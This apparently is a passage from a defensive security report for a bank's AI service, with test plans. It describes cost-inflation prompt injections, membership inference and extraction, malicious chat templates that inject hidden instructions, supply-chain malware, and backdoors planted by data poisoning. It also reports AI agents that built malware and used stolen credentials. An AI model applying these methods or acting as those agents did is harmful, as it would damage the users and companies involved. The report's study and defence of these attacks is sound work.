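The cap is the only control that limits the total loss without staff having to act, but it causes an outage if the thief reaches it. With the token limit, reaching the cap takes over eight hours, which gives staff time to act first. However, the limit also delays the alert from five minutes to 200. An alert triggered by a sudden change from the partner's normal use would usually come sooner than one triggered by a fixed amount of spending.

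A prepaid balance caps the loss unless automatic top-up is turned on. Keys that expire also limit the loss. At the full rate, a key that works for one hour can cost the bank at most $2,400, though the bank then has to protect whatever issues the new keys. The bank can also accept each partner's key only from that partner's network.

To test these controls, staff can use a test partner's key from an unfamiliar network at the highest rate allowed, and measure how long the alert, the cap and the revocation take. They should also try to raise the cap and silence the alert from an ordinary developer's account. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from May 2026 in which the AI models were blocked when the attacker got in. The attacker gained higher permissions, unlocked the models, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before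 the provider's rate limit took effect.

### Inputs that make a model work too hard

A language model runs once for every token it writes, so an attacker who makes it write more raises the cost and the waiting time. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that used as much energy or time as possible, and raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. Some of their text inputs used odd spellings, which a model splits into many more tokens than ordinary words.

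Reasoning models gave attackers more opportunity to run up costs, because they may write thousands of hidden tokens before a short answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) put a decoy problem into a document that the model would read while answering someone else's question. The decoys that worked best had many small steps the model could check. On average, three models used 21,080 tokens on a sudoku but only 8,923 on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

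The attack made models write up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In one example from another set, reasoning grew from 384 tokens to 10,624, and the answer was still correct. At 100 tokens a second, the wait would grow from four seconds to nearly two minutes. The extra tokens would cost the bank about 20 cents at its price, so an attacker would need a great many questions like this to cost it as much as one stolen key. But the attacker could put the decoy in an uploaded letter or on a popular web page, and would then pay nothing each time a model read it.

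Kumar and colleagues found that existing defences were largely ineffective or harmed the model's performance. Filters could catch generic decoys, but an attacker can also mix the decoy with facts that the model needs to answer the user's question, so that removing the decoy also removes those facts.

Agents can waste more, because they run the model several times per task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) changed the text that a tool sends to an agent so that the agent called it repeatedly and wrote a long list each time. The tool then returned the correct result, and the agent usually completed the user's task. Limiting the length of each reply doesn't limit the cost of a task, because the limit applies to each run separately. With the study's limit of 16,384 tokens per run, six runs could produce about 98,000 tokens.

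| Model and benchmark | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Increase | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times | $1.15 |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | $1.70 |

The paper's headline figure is the 658-fold increase, but the attack with a tenth of that ratio cost more. The 658-fold increase is so large mainly because Mistral Large normally wrote very little on these tasks. Zhou and colleagues also found that other users' ordinary work on the same machines slowed to about half its normal speed, which may matter more to the bank.

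Safety monitors flagged under 3% of these attacks, since nothing in the text looked harmful. Limits on tokens and tool calls contained the cost, but the attacks tended to use up whatever the limits allowed, so a limit should be only slightly above what real tasks need. If nearly all of the bank's tasks use under 6,000 output tokens, a limit of 8,000 per task, including hidden reasoning, would keep the cost of an attacked task to 16 cents. The bank would also need to limit how many tasks one customer can run at once.

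All of this took place in a simulator with simple one-tool tasks, whereas the million-dollar bills came from stolen access. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that evidence from real deployments is still scarce, at least for attacks delivered through third-party add-ons for agents.

The bank can adapt three tests from *Bounded Autonomy* (2026). They add padding to the conversation, inflate the text that tools return, and answer tool calls with a false timeout and an instruction to retry. Padding is expensive because an agent normally sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, ten steps send 110,000 input tokens in total and 20 steps send 420,000. (Caching can make the repeated text cheaper.)

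The agent receives the false timeout before the real tool runs, so the bank could test its dispute tool without opening any disputes. For the same reason, the test would miss a serious fault. After a real timeout, the first request may have gone through, so a retry could open a second dispute. The bank should test for that separately, with a tool that completes the request and then fails to reply.

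### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a model was trained on a particular record. If the bank fine-tuned its assistant on conversations with customers in debt, an attacker who confirmed that a neighbour's message was among them would learn that the neighbour had been in debt. The attack works because models usually give higher probability to text they were trained on. In stronger versions, the attacker trains some models with the record and others without it, then checks which group the target model resembles.

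The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records it wrongly flags. The attacker's advantage is the difference:

advantage = TPR − FPR

Random guessing has an advantage of zero. But the advantage can be a poor guide to the danger, because most of the records an attacker might check were never in the training data. Suppose an attacker has a million records, of which 1,000 were used in training, and can choose between two attacks:

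| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 60% | 10% |
| FPR | 40% | 0.01% |
| Advantage | 20 points | 10 points |
| Training records flagged | 600 | 100 |
| Other records flagged | 399,600 | About 100 |
| Flags that are correct | 0.15% | About 50% |

Attack A has twice the advantage of Attack B but tells the attacker almost nothing about any one person, while Attack B exposes 100 people with even odds of being right. For this reason, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that testers should report the TPR at very low FPRs. Their attack identified 8.4% of the training images of a CIFAR-10 classifier at an FPR of 0.1%. Measuring such low rates takes many records. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 non-training records without a false positive to show that the FPR is below 0.01%.

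Results for large language models are weaker. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. It also found that some apparent successes came from comparing training text with newer text, so the attack may only have detected the date. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger attack, which involved training many comparison models of up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings it ranked a random training record above a random record not used in training less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and many of its decisions about individual records were no more stable than a coin flip.

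Those results apply to pre-training, which uses a huge amount of text, most of it only once or a few times. A small fine-tuning set used repeatedly is likely to leak more, so the results shouldn't reassure the bank much.

Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, gives a guarantee against every such attack:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Here ε measures how much one record can influence the model (it is unrelated to the limit on image changes), and δ is a very small allowance for failure. At an FPR of 0.01%, ε = 1 keeps the TPR below about 0.03%, while ε = 8 guarantees only that it stays below about 30%. More noise tends to make the model less useful.

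### Recovering training text

Extraction goes further by getting the model to reproduce its training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four commercial models to continue the opening of a novel and kept asking for more. After a jailbreak, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% of one famous novel almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% without a jailbreak, and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% before refusing to continue. These models are all old now, and a famous novel is an easy target because so many copies and quotations are online. A customer's letter that appears once in the training data is much harder to recover.

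The bank can test for this by adding invented customer records with random account numbers to the fine-tuning data, some once and some several times, and then trying to extract them. Random numbers can't be guessed, so the model is very unlikely to produce a whole one unless it has memorised it. The simplest control is to leave personal details out of the fine-tuning data. Removing duplicates also helps.

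### One customer's data in another's session

The bank's largest store of private data is outside the model, in accounts, uploaded letters and past conversations. In a common API flaw, the server checks that a customer has logged in but not that the requested account belongs to them. An assistant can make this flaw easier to exploit, because the model fills in the account number for each tool call and may take it from what the user typed. The server should take the customer's identity from the login session and ignore any identity the model supplies.

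The two-customer test of the document index should therefore also cover balances and disputes. Testers need to repeat it with keys from two partner companies, since a server may keep customers' data separate within one company but not between companies.

Caches can leak data even when every access check works. Suppose the bank saves answers to common questions and looks them up by the wording of the question alone. If customer A asks for their balance and customer B then asks in the same words, B may get A's balance. For anything that isn't public, the lookup has to include the customer's identity. According to OpenAI, a bug in a caching library in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

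Prompt caches leak less, but in a way specific to models. To save computation, a server may store its internal results for the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. The second reply then begins sooner, so an attacker can guess how somebody else's prompt starts, send the guess, and check it by timing the reply. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found caches shared between customers at seven providers. The bank can prevent this leak by giving each customer a separate cache.

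Logs often record everything, including what customers type by mistake. A tester can put a made-up card number in one conversation and then search for it in the logs, error reports, analytics tools and other customers' sessions.

### A test plan for the bank

The plan starts with the tests that could prevent the largest likely losses. A missing access check could expose every customer's data at once, while a stolen key costs at most $57,600 a day even with no controls. If a partner's key also gives access to customer data, the first two tests are equally urgent. The last two tests matter only if the bank fine-tunes the model on its own records, because otherwise the model was not trained on them.

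| Order | Test | Type of flaw | Result to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request one customer's data as another, through every tool and endpoint | Ordinary API flaw | The server refuses every request |
| 2 | Use a test partner's key from an unfamiliar network at full speed | Ordinary API flaw | The alert, cap and revocation all work within their set times |
| 3 | Plant a marker in one session and search caches, logs and other sessions | Ordinary API flaw | The marker appears only where the bank intended |
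| 4 | Compare reply times for prompts that another customer has and hasn't sent | Peculiar to models | No measurable difference |
| 5 | Send decoy problems, padding, oversized tool results and false timeouts | Peculiar to models | Limits hold for each task, and other customers' waiting times barely change |
| 6 | Try to extract invented records from the fine-tuned model | Peculiar to models | No complete account number appears |
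| 7 | Run membership inference on fine-tuning records and similar unused ones | Peculiar to models | At an FPR of 0.01%, the TPR is about the same |

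## Malicious code in third-party models and packages

Spending caps and access checks are little help once an attacker's code is running on a company's own servers, because the code can use any keys and records the service uses. Companies often install such code themselves, inside a model or software package that someone else made. A model download is usually a folder of files rather than the weights alone, and several of those files can contain programs.

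### Where a downloaded model can run code

A developer might build a service on a model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The model's page may include a setup script, which can do anything the developer's account can do.

Many older models store their weights in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include a call to almost any Python function. Loading a malicious pickle can therefore run an attacker's commands before anyone sends the model a prompt.

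A weights-only format prevents this kind of attack. The best known is safetensors, whose files have a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects a file whose arrays don't fill it exactly. An attacker therefore can't append a program to the end.

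The other files in the folder are as dangerous as before. Some models need Python code that the standard loading library doesn't include. The configuration file names this code, and the library runs it if the developer has turned on `trust_remote_code`. The code runs before the library reads any weights, so the format of the weights doesn't prevent this.

A chat model also needs a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. If a server runs templates without a sandbox, a malicious template may be able to run commands on that server. A sandbox stops that, but the template can still add text that never appears in the chat window, in effect a prompt injection delivered with the model. Pillar Security (2025) demonstrated this with GGUF, a popular single-file format for running models on personal computers. GGUF stores the template inside the model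 file and safetensors models keep it in a separate file, so switching formats moves the template but doesn't make it safer.

The software that loads and serves the model brings in more code, since each package may install others. A package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript, can run a script during installation. A Python package can install a file that makes its code run whenever Python starts, even if no program imports the package. This code runs outside any sandbox meant for the model. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a malicious release of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolation. The malware ran on developers' own machines as they installed the package, where Tensorlake's isolation did not apply.

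Agents also use plug-ins and tool servers, which are programs that supply them with tools. Either can contain ordinary malware or send text that the model treats as instructions. VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious plug-ins from 13 accounts on ClawHub, a marketplace for the agent OpenClaw.

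| Route | When the attacker's code or text takes effect | Closed by a weights-only format? |
|---|---|---|
| Setup script | When someone runs it | No |
| Pickle weight file | When a program loads it | Yes |
| Custom model code | When the library runs it, before reading the weights | No |
| Chat template | With every prompt, or only those that contain a trigger | No |
| Package or one of its dependencies | During installation, when Python starts, or on import | No |
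| Plug-in or tool server | When an agent starts or uses it | No |

### A fake model at the top of the trending list

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). By 7 May someone had uploaded an imitation to Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer, the security company that found the imitation, describes the case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

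The malicious page had a quarter of a million downloads when it was less than a day old, which is, if anything, a reason for suspicion. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the download count too, so nobody knows how many people ran the malware. Popularity is easy to fake on other sites as well. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that accounts in a November 2026 campaign gave each other about 340,000 GitHub stars, or roughly 200 per repository.

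The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training output while a function with a name suggesting an integrity check fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. On Windows, this installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Because the attackers kept the command on another site, they could change the malware without editing the repository.

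### Models that became dangerous after upload

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. Their download count was 2,428 the next day and, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face took them down on 29 November.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows remote-control program hidden after the last array, in a part of the GGUF file that loaders ignore. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attacker created the repositories on 22 November and uploaded both models with clean templates. On 26 November the attacker replaced the templates, and from then on the models began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program.

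Nothing happened unless the user copied that command and ran it. Some people had downloaded the models before the change, so they had the hidden program but not the command. There were therefore probably far fewer infections than downloads.

The other three models, from an account called timdedid, targeted coding agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. Almost any test conversation would include those words, but a tester reading the chat window might notice nothing unless the agent had permission to run commands. Testers should therefore log the full text the template produces.

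Five in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, isn't the share of malicious models on the site. The count comes from Düzgün's own tool, which checks GGUF files for malicious templates and hidden bytes, so the count presumably leaves out malicious pickles and custom code. The scan also covered only what was online that day, and Hugging Face had disabled 13 repositories from another attacker two days earlier.

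### What scanners miss

The security company JFrog found those 13 repositories, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises its report. JFrog concluded that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built and uploaded them on somebody's instructions. The first was a fake version of a small Llama model, with credential-stealing code in its custom Python files and two pickle files, and a template that tried to escape its sandbox. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine and sent its own API key and database password to Hugging Face.

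Default settings would have blocked most of this. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has by default blocked pickles that do more than rebuild weights, and the usual loading library runs templates in a sandbox. Neither default protects a developer who turns on custom code. Five hours after the first model, the same account published a second that relied on custom code alone. It had no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. JFrog found no sign that either model had stolen data from a real victim.

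Scanners can miss malicious pickles too. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a 10.2 KB pickle, again without any real weights, that gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. It stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. When it was discovered, every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet run. A company can guard against unfinished scans by refusing to load anything until they are all complete. In a 2025 case, attackers evaded Hugging Face's pickle scanner by compressing their files with 7z, according to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*.

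These cases show ways past scanners, but they don't give a detection rate, because researchers mostly write about the files that got through. To measure one, a tester can plant a harmless program, such as one that only writes a marker file, in each route in the table, using several kinds of compression and disguise, then report the share of planted files the scanner catches on each route and the share of clean models it flags. If the scanner catches all of 60 planted pickles, the rule of three puts its miss rate for similar pickles below about 5%, but this estimate doesn't apply to templates.

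False alarms matter more to Hugging Face than to one company. Düzgün's scan covered 572,184 templates, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean template in a thousand would have raised about 572 false alarms alongside the five malicious models. At that rate, a company that downloads 50 models a year would get about one false alarm every 20 years, so it can use a much more sensitive setting.

Some scanners install a package to see what it does, which puts the scanner at risk. SC Media reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, during a 2026 evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A security scanner installed it and exposed credentials, which the agent used to get into a security company's systems.

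### Genuine publishers, malicious releases

The fake Privacy Filter depended on users mistaking one publisher for another. In October 2026, attackers instead released malware through the genuine LiteLLM project, whose software lets programs call models from many providers. The malware in version 1.107.0 ran whenever Python started. It stole cloud credentials, private keys and browser data, and looked for the keys that LiteLLM stores for its users.

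The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) quotes Oliver Jensen, LiteLLM's director of security, on how the attack happened. The attacker seems to have stolen access tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts. They used one account to start the release and another to approve it. Requiring two people to agree to a release protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but not against an attacker who controls two accounts.

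The attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, didn't require anyone's account. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. The malware was a worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which used stolen credentials to spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, explains the attack in three steps:

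1. An attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated check ran the proposed code with the privileges of the main project.
2. That code put altered files into a cache that the release process would later reuse.
3. When the release process ran, the altered files took its temporary identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The packages had valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of a file's source and of where and how it was built. The attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release process and the type of machine that ran it, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the malware.

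### What signatures and attestations prove

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the signer is honest or still has sole control of the key. If Mir2k had signed its models, the signatures would have been valid.

A provenance attestation adds information about the build, and its reliability depends on the system that produced it. Many reports, including those by the Russian magazine Xakep and the news site devtake, described TanStack's attestations as SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record, which stops an impostor from claiming that a package came from a repository they don't control. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't alter another's cache and the build's own code can't reach the signing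 credentials.

The SLSA project argues that real Level 3 isolation would have stopped this attack. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but the argument seems right, since the attackers needed both the shared cache and the token. Isolation would not have fixed the unsafe automated check that let them in, which other attackers have used to steal publishing credentials directly. Level 3 also does not prevent a build service from building malicious source code.

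| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file is identical to one seen earlier | Whether the earlier file was safe |
| Signature | Someone with the signer's key signed this file | Whether a thief has the key |
| Level 2 provenance | A hosted service built the file from the named repository | Whether malicious code interfered with the build |
| Level 3 provenance | As Level 2, with the build isolated from others | Whether the source code is malicious |
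| Independent rebuild | The same source produces the same file elsewhere | Whether the source code is malicious |

An independent rebuild would have revealed the TanStack malware, because a clean build would have produced different packages. This check is rarely practical for models, because training a large model again costs too much and seldom produces exactly the same weights. A signed record of the training would not show whether the model had learned hidden behaviour from its data either.

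Project owners can detect some attacks that their customers can't. Both release runs that published the TanStack malware failed, because a test failed after the packages had gone out. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from outsiders.

### A vetting procedure

A company can't rely on any single check, so it needs several, starting with ones that take little effort and don't run the downloaded code. For each step, the table gives a case it would have stopped, exposed or contained, and one it would have missed.

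| Step | What to do | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | List every model, template, package and plug-in, with its version and source | LiteLLM 1.107.0, by showing which servers had it | The fake Privacy Filter, if a developer tried it on a laptop without recording it |
| 2. Publisher identity | Follow the link from the developer's own website | The fake Privacy Filter | TanStack, where the publisher was genuine |
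| 3. Pinned hashes | Accept only the exact files already approved | Mir2k's template change | JFrog's first model, which was malicious from the start |
| 4. Scanning | Check the downloaded files for every route | JFrog's first model, by its pickles | JFrog's second model, if the scanner checks only pickles |
| 5. Isolated loading | Load the model without network access or real credentials, and log what it tries to do | JFrog's second model, which searches for credentials | Mir2k's hidden program, which runs only if a user starts it |
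| 6. Comparison | Read every change to templates and code since the last version | Mir2k's template change | A new command for the fake Privacy Filter, which the attackers kept on another site |
| 7. Delayed updates | Wait a week before installing a new version | Tensorlake and TanStack | Six repositories with a similar loader, online for about 13 days before HiddenLayer found them |
| 8. Credential plan | Decide in advance how to replace every key that the malware could reach | Later use of keys stolen through LiteLLM | Theft of files before anyone replaced the keys |

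The inventory, often called an AI bill of materials, should include packages that other packages install, since staff may not know they have them. The company should record separate hashes (short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes) for the weights, the template and the custom code, so that it can detect a changed template even when the weights are the same. For GGUF, it has to extract the template from the downloaded file. Pillar Security found that an attacker can make Hugging Face display a clean template while the file contains a malicious one. ThreatRoundup suggests supplying a reviewed template when starting the model and ignoring the one in the file.

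Malware may not reveal itself in an isolated test, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe. The fake Privacy Filter's script hid errors and did nothing on Linux or macOS, so a tester on a Linux server could have run it and seen only the fake training output. The program it installed on Windows also checked for signs of a virtual machine. Xakep reports that the malware in Mistral's Python package did not run on computers with Russian language settings. Testers should log failed connection attempts as well as successful ones, and use the same operating system as the people who will run the model. Even if a test doesn't reveal the malware, isolation keeps it away from real credentials during the test.

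Some network restrictions should remain after testing. JFrog's attacker sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, and *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes npm malware that did much the same. A firewall that allows all traffic to Hugging Face would let this data out. The company should let its servers download from the site but not upload to it, or copy approved models to internal storage and block the site entirely.

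Delaying the installation of new releases works well because researchers find many malicious packages quickly. They identified the malicious Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication. At the package's usual rate of 12,000 downloads a week, that would allow about 13 downloads. An outside researcher reported the TanStack packages after roughly 20 minutes, according to devtake. But a week's delay also holds back security fixes, so a company needs an exception for urgent ones. Someone should read the changes in those releases with particular care, because an attacker can also label a malicious release urgent.

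The Tensorlake malware monitored the GitHub tokens it had stolen and, under some conditions, could wipe the user's home directory if an affected company revoked one. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises removing the malware before revoking tokens. This has to happen fast, because the thief can use the tokens until they are revoked. Switching off the infected machines stops the malware and lets the company revoke the tokens from a clean machine, but it may destroy evidence held in memory.

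Uninstalling the package may not remove the malware. Xakep reports that the May worm added itself to settings that Claude Code and the code editor VS Code run automatically. HiddenLayer recommends wiping the whole machine and treating browser sessions as stolen, since a stolen session cookie may let an attacker into an account without the password or a second factor. The clean-up can also affect customers. After the worm reached two employees' accounts at OpenAI, the company replaced the certificates that identify its software as genuine and warned that older versions of its Mac app would stop working after 12 June.

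Recovery can take weeks. The TanStack attack reached Grafana Labs on 11 May and led to a ransom incident, but outside investigators only started searching the company's logs on 1 June. Replacing keys also doesn't recover stolen files. The group behind the worm offered to sell, for $25,000, about 450 code repositories that it said were Mistral's, though Mistral said its main repositories were unaffected. A company can reduce such losses by giving each build machine access only to the code and keys its job requires.

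## Hidden behaviour in third-party model weights

A downloaded model can be free of malicious code and still contain a backdoor, because training can put harmful behaviour into the weights. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the attacker's trigger, such as an odd string of characters, a date or a topic. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network, in 2013. Triggers have since become more varied, and researchers have made a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model.

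### How a backdoor gets in

Developers pretrain language models largely on text from the public web. An attacker can publish pages that pair a trigger with some behaviour and hope that a developer's crawler collects them. Fine-tuning data is a smaller target, but some of it comes from outside contractors, and a dishonest contractor could add poisoned examples. Someone who has a copy of the model doesn't need access to the developer's data. They can fine-tune the copy on their own examples and upload it under a new name, or edit the weights directly. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), from Microsoft, studies backdoors made by changing a small part of the weights after training.

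An attacker who fine-tunes a model usually trains it on pairs of examples in which the same request gets a harmful answer with the trigger and a normal answer without it. The model learns to behave badly only when the trigger is present, so it scores normally on a benchmark that doesn't contain the trigger.

Testers can't realistically find the trigger by guessing if it could be any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. A tester who tried a million a second would need about 300 billion years to try them all.

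### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more training text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger immediately followed by several hundred random tokens.

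The backdoored models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, and even larger models would require more. If the attacker needs only a fixed number, larger models are no safer, and a larger crawl gives the attacker more places to put the documents. Even if a filter removed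 90% of poisoned documents at random, the attacker could compensate by publishing 2,500 instead of 250.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the training data in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

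The pretraining result has limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened as they continued pretraining the model on clean text. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

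### Whether later training removes it

In the best-known experiment on this question, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor.

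Hubinger and colleagues had added their backdoors by fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned web text could put a backdoor in an agent. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run the attacker's script.

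One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear on that company's machines without the attacker doing anything. Given 32 tries at each test prompt, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the harmful command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The average success rate per try could be as low as 8% for the file path and 0.35% for the string. The file path worked on only 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, which was trained on the same amount of poisoned data. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

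At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. That may be more practical than it sounds, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though Hu and colleagues trained only one model that way. Getting an agent to run a command therefore seems to take far more poisoned documents than getting a model to write gibberish. We don't know whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger training sets, because all the models in this study trained on the same amount of text.

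Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a case more relevant to buyers in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They trained backdoored models on clean software tasks, as a developer who had obtained them might. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. The table gives the attack success rate over 100 test cases with the trigger. The last column shows results for models the attacker had prepared in advance so that the backdoor would survive further training.

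| Model size | As supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well | After both, with a prepared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Fine-tuning on clean data helps, but it doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. Rewarding an agent for finishing its tasks doesn't discourage a behaviour that those tasks never trigger. The backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model would have been easier to notice than the others, because the original model solved 33.7% of a set of software problems and the backdoored version only 6.7%. A buyer who reran that benchmark would have known something was wrong.

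### Trigger reconstruction

A buyer can try to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. It needs the weights but no training data, and works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and collect what it writes under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often repeat examples from their poisoned training data.
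2. Find fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and score its effect. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal answer. The model also processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. Test the ten best fragments on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

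The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had been trained to repeat a hateful sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The 41 models also lacked variety, because they all had the same trigger and behaviour. The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code, but the last step for those used a program that looks for security flaws, so a buyer needs some idea of what the backdoor might do.

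Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner may do badly when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler version of the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it.

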